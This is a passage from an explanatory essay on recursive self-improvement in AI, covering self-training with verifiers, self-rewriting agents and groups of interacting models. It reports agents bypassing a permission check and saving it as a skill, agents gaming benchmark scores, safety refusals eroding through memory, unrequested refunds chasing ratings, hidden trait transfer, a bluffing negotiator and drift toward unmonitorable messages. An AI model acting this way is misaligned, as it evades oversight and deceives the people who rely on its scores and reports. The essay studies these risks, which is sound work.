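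Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of rare material. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, and only one called it collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure in future models, because existing internet data remains available after each training run. They do expect models to lose some rare material, but say nobody knows how much. That seems to me the right reading of the evidence so far.

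Synthetic data can also work well if it has a better source than the model being trained. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text that other models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One with about 600 million parameters was trained on far less text than a similar-sized model from Alibaba, but scored within 5 points of it on multiple-choice tests. It did worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which the articles didn't supply. Stronger models produced the training text in a single step, so the result is little evidence of what a model can achieve by training on its own outputs.

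### Self-play

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a system becoming much better by learning from its own output. David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2017 and 2018. Starting with only the rules, it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

1. A neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win.
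2. A search uses those numbers to explore about 800 continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. Because the search looks ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate towards the actual result.
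5. The improved network guides the next search, which therefore provides better targets.

In symbols, training reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move.

AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Its progress in chess had largely flattened by the end of the training run. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6.

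AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, yet it didn't collapse. The rules of chess, not the network, determined the result of each finished game, so when a bad idea led to defeats, training corrected it. Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the search so that the program kept trying unusual moves it would otherwise have dropped. But chess is unusually well suited to this method, because its rules allow a perfect simulation of the game and give an undisputed result at the end.

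### Language models that learn from checked answers

Something similar can work for language models because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 62,615,533 by hand could take hundreds of divisions, while checking that they are 7,907 and 7,919 takes one multiplication.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 20% of its attempts. If it trains on everything it writes, 80% of its training examples are wrong. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem and a verifier discards the failures, it has at least one correct solution to about 97% of the problems. Training on those solutions then makes the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt. The verifier supplies the information about which of the model's own solutions to learn from.

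In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own reasoning, using an answer key to check its answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked it to write reasoning that led there, so it could also learn from problems it couldn't yet solve. It scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, about the same as a model 30 times larger. The same model trained to answer directly scored 60%. Because a lucky guess can also match the answer key, a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was good. Chen and colleagues describe later methods that score the intermediate steps as well.

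STaR used questions and answers written by people. In Absolute Zero (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single model write programming puzzles and solve them, and a computer checked the answers by running the code. The model got no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solved, and otherwise got more for harder ones. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests from 24% to 39%. The model saw no human-written puzzles during this stage, but it had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Chen and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or mostly brings out ones the model already has.

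R-Zero, another system from 2025, shows that a model's training answers can become less accurate without an outside check. One copy of a model set mathematics problems, and a second copy learned to solve them, treating its own most common answer to each problem as correct. The second copy's scores improved at first, but as the problems became harder, the share of those answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds.

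### How good the verifier has to be

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability and find that the strongest cases of self-improvement use the most reliable ones. They call this a pattern in the papers they surveyed, not a measured law.

| Verifier | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A proof follows from its axioms | Someone may have stated the wrong theorem |
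| Tests or running code | The work passes the cases tried | A faulty program may pass them |
| Model acting as judge | An answer looks good to another model | It may favour long answers or its own style |
| The model's own confidence | The model finds an answer likely | It may be confidently wrong |

The usefulness of each kind of grader also depends on how many tasks it covers. A model can try to grade a short story, for example, which a proof checker can't do.

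An imperfect verifier can still help by selecting which synthetic data a model trains on. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), researchers trained a model on 10 million synthetic solutions to a numerical problem. The model that generated them had been trained on a fiftieth as many examples. Without selection, the new model did worse than its predecessor. With perfect selection, its accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook its predecessor when selection quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

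That result covers a single round. Over many rounds, a verifier's mistakes matter more because the model learns them too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, started with an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits. They had it generate more digits, filtered them with an outside verifier and retrained it on the ones that passed. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images, while unfiltered retraining produced blurry, repetitive ones. But they also proved that, in linear models, repeated filtering pulls the estimate towards the verifier's own. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

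Models do worst when they check their own work. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly just rewording. After a single outside check in the third round, their revisions contained more new information again. Self-checking can still help, since models have improved at mathematics and science by training on solutions they had filtered themselves. But this kind of filter lets confident mistakes through, and training then reinforces them.

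Even a sound verifier doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues describe programming experiments with a reliable pass-or-fail signal in which the success rate rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes almost to zero. In other training loops, the problem generator settles on a narrow range of problems, leaving the solver with nothing new to learn. And if a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will almost certainly produce no solution for the verifier to accept.

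### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A verifier that checks only whether answers are correct can miss traits that a model passes on through them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

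A teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code passed on its misalignment in the same way. Although Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. The original model gave none, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message that any reader could pick up. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about two networks that start from the same weights, one of which has then changed slightly. If the second network takes a small training step to imitate the first one's outputs, on any subject, that step can't move it away from the first one's new behaviour and generally moves it closer. The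 theorem doesn't cover unrelated networks, because they have no common starting point.

In a self-training loop, the teacher and student usually share a base model. Developers can therefore read all the data, find nothing wrong with it and still pass on an unwanted trait. The experiments covered only one transfer from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a trait would grow stronger over many generations.

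### Drift over repeated updates

Behaviour can also drift without any hidden signal, because an update that improves performance may weaken a safeguard that nobody is measuring. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The other finishes its task, gets a high score and saves the workaround as a reusable skill, and a later model trained on its work may learn to do the same. If the score counts finished tasks but not permission violations, the self-improvement loop will keep selecting the workaround.

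Shao and colleagues found this kind of drift in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). A coding agent that had refused 99.4% of harmful requests refused only 54.4% after it began using a memory of its own past work, although its weights hadn't changed and nobody had attacked it. In another example, a customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds led to good ratings and started offering them to people who hadn't asked.

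Neither agent needed a goal of its own to behave like this. The refunds served the goal the agent already had, as measured by ratings. A version of Absolute Zero based on a Llama model wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to outsmart other machines and less intelligent humans. This looks more ominous, but one such passage is weak evidence of a lasting aim, as are the malicious answers of misaligned models.

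There is little long-term evidence. Gong and colleagues caution that many of the studies people cite here show a single failure, not a change that builds up over successive updates. They also note that two generations may fail in the same way because of a shared cause, even if neither passed the problem to the other. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to keep the intermediate versions and test safety separately from performance.

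### Decay, plateau or growth

When a model is trained repeatedly on its own outputs, it improves if the training loop takes in information faster than it loses it, and decays if the loss is faster. Old data, fresh observations and verifiers can all supply that information. With a verifier, improvement lasts only as long as the model can still find answers that the verifier scores as better. If the loop sets harder problems as the model learns, improvement can continue for longer, but only while the verifier remains reliable on those problems.

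None of these experiments shows an intelligence explosion. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person, but it never changed the learning method that people had written for it. Its self-refinement was bounded, although the limit was far above human ability. It also remained easy to control, because its skill at chess gave it no way to act outside the game.

People can automate much of a model's training and still control its direction. Chen and colleagues describe a system that ran all further training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help, choosing data, starting training runs and deciding which changes to keep. When its internal score kept rising but an outside measure didn't, it stopped relying on the internal score. The system finished eighth among roughly 4,000 entries in a public competition. People had chosen its objective and the range of changes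 it could try.

Choosing an objective is harder to automate because there is no set of correct answers for whether a question is worth asking. In one test, 12 leading models tended to rate 1,099 research proposals too favourably. Better judges could correct that, but they might not detect when a loop with excellent scores is pursuing something that is no longer useful. For now, people still do most of that checking.

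## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaZero never changed its own learning method, but since 2025 several groups have built agents that can change part of themselves. Most of these agents rewrite the language model's scaffold and leave the model unchanged, because training a new model costs far more.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The theoretical Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes instead of requiring a proof. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. It repeatedly creates modified versions and keeps the working ones in an archive.

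1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tries the child on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents face another 140. Children that no longer run, or can no longer edit code, don't enter the archive.

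The underlying model's weights stayed fixed throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits, so any improvement had to come from the scaffold.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Luck probably explains some of the difference. A score based on 50 tasks can easily be six or seven points too high or too low, and choosing the top scorer out of dozens favours agents whose scores were too high by chance.

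The improvements were sensible, ordinary engineering. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, whereas its descendants could view selected lines and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. These changes helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23% and 33%.

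Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with one part removed at a time. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents never worked on their successors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other version had no archive, and every new agent built on the latest one that still worked, so a single bad edit made later progress harder. With the archive, the search could recover from setbacks, and the best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents.

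### Better at the task or better at improving

An agent that becomes better at programming doesn't necessarily become better at improving agents. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) doesn't apply the term "self-improving" to systems in which a separate agent improves the one that does the task, because the gains don't feed into the next round of improvement. For gains to carry over, the improved agent must take over the editing and be better at it than the agent it replaced.

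To find out, researchers can give the old and new versions the same starting agent and the same number of attempts to improve it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, turn this into a measurement:

imp@k = test score of the best agent found in k attempts − test score of the starting agent

An agent's ability to improve other agents can be measured by holding it fixed while it modifies a standard agent. Suppose an agent has raised its own score from 20% to 50%, but its old and new versions each raise the standard agent's score by 10 points. The agent has become better only at the task, through ordinary optimisation. If the new version instead raises the standard agent's score by 15 points, there has been one step of recursion. For gains to compound, later versions would have to keep improving the standard agent by more than their predecessors did.

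The Darwin Gödel Machine passes a rough version of this test in programming, since improved agents found better successors than the original agent did. But solving a programming task and editing a coding agent require much the same skill. *Hyperagents* reports a test of agents from versions of the system that people had adapted to reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. These agents had to build programs for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, they achieved little or no improvement, much like the agent that had never improved itself.

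Even within programming, the two skills can come apart. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the systems covered by the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses parents by how productive their families are:

family productivity = successes of an agent and all its descendants ÷ all their trials

The Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks agents by the average score of their family. Its designers chose this measure because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. For example, an agent that solves 40% of its tasks but whose family averages 55% ranks above one that solves 50% but whose family averages 40%.

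In *Hyperagents*, agents can also edit their own improvement procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the part that decides how to look for the next change. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the code that does the task and the code that makes improvements, and it can rewrite all of it. One task was to predict whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. The best hyperagent was right 71% of the time in the median of five runs, compared with 63% for a reviewer designed by people. When the code that makes improvements couldn't change, the median stayed at zero. The hyperagents also gave themselves a lasting memory and ways of tracking their performance.

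Hyperagents that had learned on tasks involving papers and robots did much better than the original agent at building mathematics graders. Nearly all of this advantage came from the code they used to make improvements, and very little came from the task code they carried over. This is better evidence of recursion than a rising benchmark score because the experiment directly measures the ability to improve something else.

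However, the first mathematics grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of what carried over may have been the habit of fixing formats. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to paper review scored 59%, and its difference from 71% wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments used fixed models and tests, write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

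Letting a model design its own improvement procedure may also help only if the model is capable. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its improvement process as it went along. This worked better than more rigid procedures when the model was strong, but worse when it was weaker.

### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) searches for better algorithms in much the same way as the Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better agents. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that runs and scores each candidate. The system draws earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models, which suggest edits. It then runs each edited program and stores it with its new score. The system runs easy tests first to reject poor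 candidates with little computation, and it keeps a varied collection of programs so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.

The automatic evaluator lets the search continue for thousands of suggestions without a person checking each one. It also restricts AlphaEvolve to problems that a computer can score. Google's infrastructure provides many of these. One rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise go unused. Another rule, for dividing large matrix multiplications into smaller blocks, sped up by 23% a routine used to train Gemini and cut the model's total training time by 1%.

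Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so the model has helped to train its successors faster. But one round of this loop would shorten a 100-day training run by only one day. If every round saved another 1%, training would become twice as fast after 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues say that each round takes months. At three months a round, 69 rounds would take about 17 years, even if the savings never became harder to find.

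Further savings would become harder to find in that routine. If making it 23% faster cut total training time by only 1%, it must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would save only about 5%.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because Google can improve many parts of its systems at once, and many small gains can add up to a large one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, the agent also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

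Faster training can improve AlphaEvolve only indirectly, by saving computing power that Google could spend on building a stronger Gemini. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, but they didn't measure how much the 1% saving contributed to any later model or discovery. A more direct kind of recursion occurs within a single search, where the models also evolve the instructions in their own prompts. AlphaEvolve did worse without this feature at finding ways to multiply matrices, so some of the changes it makes to itself improve its search.

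### Agents that improve AI research

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an agent work on the code for training a small language model. In his project, autoresearch, the agent tries one change after another and keeps those that improve the result. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agent kept 20 of roughly 700 changes, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. The gains also held for a model with twice as many layers.

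In Autoresearch, an agent proposed changes that made a small model train faster. This automates part of AI research, but the small model does none of that research, and its faster training didn't make the agent better at proposing changes. By the test for recursion, this is ordinary optimisation. It would become part of a recursive process if people used the discoveries to train a better research agent.

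The startup Weco AI came closer with AIDE², which it announced in July 2026. Its earlier agent, AIDE, does machine-learning engineering by trying many versions of a program and building on the promising ones. AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites this agent. The industry conference AI Engineer describes the loop as selecting improvements "under fixed evaluation budgets". A 2026 blog post by the technology company Noqta, *AIDE²*, reports that the system rewrote its research agent for eight days without human help and eventually beat a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

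This result is impressive, and the system that improved was itself a research agent. But building good machine-learning programs isn't quite the same task as rewriting the agent that builds them, so beating a hand-tuned scaffold doesn't show recursion. To show that, the improved agent would have to run the outer loop and, on an equal budget, find better agents than the original outer loop does.

Some systems also train the model. *SIA-W* first improves the scaffold and then adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning on the task. On a legal benchmark, this combination scored 16 points higher than scaffold changes alone. Frozen weights had evidently limited the agent, but the measured gain was again in task performance.

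### When the test can change

In most of these experiments, people chose a test and the system tried to score higher on it. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), argues that the test "becomes a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". Once an agent solves every task, the scores no longer distinguish a better version from an equally good one. The stationarity dichotomy uses the same reasoning, that gains must fade if the range of possible improvement stays fixed.

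A fixed test limits what the system can select for, but the agents it produces can also improve on other tasks. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot. Some tests also have no maximum score. AlphaEvolve can keep looking for a faster program until it reaches a mathematical or physical limit, which may be far off.

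Agents can also raise their score without doing the task, as some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's descendants did. A test that never changes gives a system many chances to find such shortcuts.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let agents and their evaluators evolve together. The search runs in phases, with one AI evaluator fixed during each phase so that scores remain comparable. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people have accepted or rejected. At the end of the phase, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it performs better, and the system then erases every score that depended on the old one.

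The anchor limits how much worse an evaluator can become. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate of Q is off by at most η. If the new evaluator has the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With estimates accurate to within two percentage points, a replacement can be at most four points worse than the evaluator before it.

Iacob and colleagues tested the method on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They compared the method with a search whose evaluator never changed. They ran both searches at the model's low reasoning setting, then ran the resulting scaffolds at higher settings as well, which let the model reason for longer.

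| Reasoning setting | Ordinary scaffold | Evolved with a fixed evaluator | Evolved with changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The two searches were about level at first, but the one with a fixed evaluator then stopped finding better agents while the other continued. This supports Iacob's argument about the ceiling, but at high effort the better of the two evolved scaffolds gained less than three points over the ordinary one, and the other gained nothing. Much of what the scaffolds added at low effort may be work the model can do itself when it has more time to think.

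Evaluators that evolve with the agents are most useful where no automatic test exists, as in writing scientific papers. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of papers from writing agents that had evolved alongside their reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. The papers were better at convincing AI judges, but the science may not have been better.

Examples with known answers also can't show which of two evaluators is better if both get every example right. Iacob and colleagues try to solve this by also rewarding new evaluators for rejecting work that the previous one accepted. In their experiments, this corrected reviewers that had been too lenient towards AI-written papers. But some of the accepted papers may have deserved acceptance, so a reviewer can earn this reward by becoming harsher without becoming more accurate. The examples with known answers are still needed to check its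 accuracy.

If a system could also rewrite the anchor, it could choose examples that its preferred evaluator already gets right, which would make its scores meaningless. The damage could also be gradual. Gong and colleagues warn that if a system revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected, it may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots.

Control over the test also matters for goal autonomy, because a system that could freely replace its test would in effect choose what it pursues. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can't do this, since people fixed the anchor and the rules for replacing evaluators. An expert quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) says people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. He adds that an open-ended process may stop after its first round if the AI can't tell whether its results are good.

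### Faults that pass to descendants

When an agent edits a copy of itself, the copy keeps everything the edit doesn't change, including any faults. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, one agent introduced changes that many later agents built on. A security flaw in that agent could have spread just as widely. Testing removes such a flaw only if the flaw lowers the agent's score. If each edit has a 1% chance of adding a flaw that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such flaw after 50 edits is about 40%.

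The danger is greater if the agent and its evaluator share code. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine's DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted edits changed parts used by both the programmer and the reviewer. Sharing code makes the search more efficient because one edit can improve both, but a bad edit could cause the programmer to make a mistake and the reviewer to miss it. The fixed examples and the benchmark's own tests offer some protection, but only against faults they can detect.

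An agent can also pass on faults through its memory. Gong and colleagues describe how a solution that was safe in one situation can become a general skill after the agent has lost the record of what made it safe. Deleting the original memory may then help little, because later skills already depend on it.

Engineers can read the code of these agents, which gives them an advantage over people trying to repair a model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also records which agent produced which, so engineers can trace a fault to the edit that introduced it, find the descendants that inherited it and return to an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues kept their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of malicious behaviour. However, they warn that repeated self-editing could make an agent's workings too complicated for people to understand. Engineers might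 then not notice when they need to return to an earlier version.

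## Groups of models that respond to one another

Models can also influence one another without any change to their code or weights, if one model's output becomes another's input. A group connected like this may behave in ways that tests of a single member don't reveal. This can happen even if the members aren't intelligent. In the stock-market crash of May 2010, for example, trading programs deepened a fall in prices by reacting to one another's sales. Because language models exchange readable sentences, observers can easily follow their interactions, but can also very easily read too much into them.

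### The Facebook negotiators

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots at Facebook to bargain. Two agents saw the same small collection of books, hats and balls and had to divide it by exchanging messages. Each had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole collection. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers added reinforcement learning. In this stage, an agent negotiated with a partner and received a score equal to the value of the items it won.

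When both agents learned in this way, their messages drifted away from English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained they hadn't included a reward for speaking normally, according to WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017). One bot wrote "i i can i i i everything else", which apparently meant it would take three items and leave the rest. If repeating a word happens to win an extra ball, training makes the speaker repeat it more often and the listener respond to it more reliably, and neither is rewarded for returning to normal grammar.

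Lewis and colleagues therefore let only one agent learn. Its partner had been trained to imitate people and was then kept fixed, so it responded best to ordinary English. They also kept training the learning agent on the human dialogues, much as old data protects a model that trains on its own output. Against the imitating model, the improved agent averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2. It sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that it could "concede" it later. The agent learned this bluff without anyone programming it, and the bluff served the goal that people had set.

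In June, Facebook wrote on its engineering blog that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) traces alarming British newspaper stories in early August to a single Facebook post from June. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". An Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

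There was no emergency shutdown. The June paper already described the fixed partner, so the researchers had dealt with the drift weeks before the headlines appeared. Kahn (2026) recounts in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, for whom the shorthand was useless, and that they carried on with the research. Even some of the corrections were muddled. WTOP quoted a commentator who said Facebook had shut the program down after all, because the bots had failed to negotiate.

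The researchers could read every message and see the deal that followed, so the agents' language wasn't secret in any practical sense. But the experiment shows that training agents together for results alone can make their messages harder for people to follow. Other researchers have seen agents invent signals in cooperative games. Kahn expects that agents that keep learning from one another by reinforcement could develop communication that people would struggle to monitor.

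### How a group settles on a name

The Facebook agents changed because training altered their weights. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that groups of language models can develop shared habits while their weights stay fixed, using only a short memory of past encounters.

One experiment used a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents from a group of 24 each pick a "name" from a list of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees its last five rounds, including its partners' choices. The prompt doesn't mention that there is a group, and agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group.

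At first most encounters failed. Then one letter spread until every agent was using it. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement. A simple mathematical model of the game predicted how agreement would rise. The agreement is therefore emergent in the complexity-science sense, and it made the group easier to predict.

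The winning letter was harder to predict. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in their first choice. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and examined how Llama 3.1 responded to different histories. It chose M 51% of the time in its first round and 49% in its second, both consistent with chance, but 56% in its third.

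The bias came from how the model responded to its failures. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, an agent chose Q 45% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout that history, it chose M 85% of the time, rather than the 45% expected if it treated the letters alike. Differences of this kind gave M an early lead, which successful encounters then reinforced.

A single model also has this bias, but only once it has a history, so it goes a little too far to say, as people often do, that the bias exists only in the group. A tester could discover it by giving one model invented memories. With two letters and five remembered rounds, there are 1,024 possible histories, which is manageable, but with ten letters there are 10 billion. Running the group is therefore often the only practical way to find such biases, although testing models one at a time could reveal them in principle.

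Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions that a group had already adopted. They added agents scripted to use the other letter every time. Experiments with people had suggested that a committed minority of about 25% can change a convention. With models, the threshold depended heavily on the model and the letter. In one case 2% was enough, or one agent in a group of 48. In another it took 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

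Researchers scripted the committed agents, so this isn't evidence that models organise revolts. The result is more worrying as a security problem, since an attacker who controls a few agents might shift the behaviour of many. It is uncertain how far this applies to real systems, because the agents in these experiments were all copies of one model, met at random and had nothing at stake except the choice of a letter.

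### Two copies of Claude

In both of these experiments, people gave the agents a goal. Anthropic left out the goal in a test for the system card of Claude Opus 4, its 2025 report on that model. It connected two copies of the model, gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Some ended in strings of emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't trained the model to behave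 this way.

An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* popularised an explanation based on feedback, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the message it receives. If each reply were 10% more rapturous than the message before it, the 30th reply would be about 17 times as rapturous as the first message. A tendency too slight to notice in one answer could therefore dominate a long conversation. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the original tendency.

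The pattern also depended on the setup. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role, it reached that stage within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies a figure of over 90% to the whole progression, but Anthropic gave that figure only for the shift to discussing consciousness.

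Ko and Geiping's own experiments suggest that models commonly settle into a pattern, but that the pattern varies by model. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages on different topics were more like each other than like any other model's. When different models were paired, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew other models into commenting on the conversation, as it tended to do itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A developer who knew only how each model talks to itself could therefore partly predict how a mixed pair would behave.

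Later versions of Claude settled into different patterns. In an April 2026 system card, Anthropic reported the bliss state in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Most conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 shrank to single emoji. Of the conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end.

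Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found the bliss state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They ran only five conversations per model, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model that never reaches a state in 200 conversations probably has a true rate below 1.5%. The two studies used different prompts and definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted compressed, symbolic exchanges as bliss, whereas Anthropic put emoji exchanges in a separate category.

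They also tested whether these conversations, which had formed a feedback loop that nobody designed, made the models more dangerous, and found no sign that they did. Afterwards, most of the models with room to improve gave safe answers to harmful requests more often, and the gains were largest in models that had reached the bliss state. The spiritual content may not have been the cause, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer.

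### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents typically used a program called OpenClaw, which prompted them every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Within days they seemed to have founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and begun planning a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

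People were much more involved than the site suggested. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Kahn describes an investigation of three viral screenshots about private communication. Two led to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

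The ownership figure shows that the number of agents was a poor guide to the number of independent participants. It doesn't show that people wrote the posts, since one person can leave 88 agents running. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the interaction loop, an assumption that these findings undermine.

Even the posts that agents did write may not reflect a plan. Kahn points out that the agents' weights were fixed, so, unlike the Facebook bots, they couldn't learn from experience that a private language was useful. Their training text included science fiction, Reddit threads and probably news reports about the 2017 experiment, so a bot posting on a forum for bots was likely to ask for a private channel. Once one agent had posted such a request, others read it and continued the theme.

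Li tried to separate human prompting from the agents' own activity by timing. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it now and then should make the intervals irregular. The measure is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

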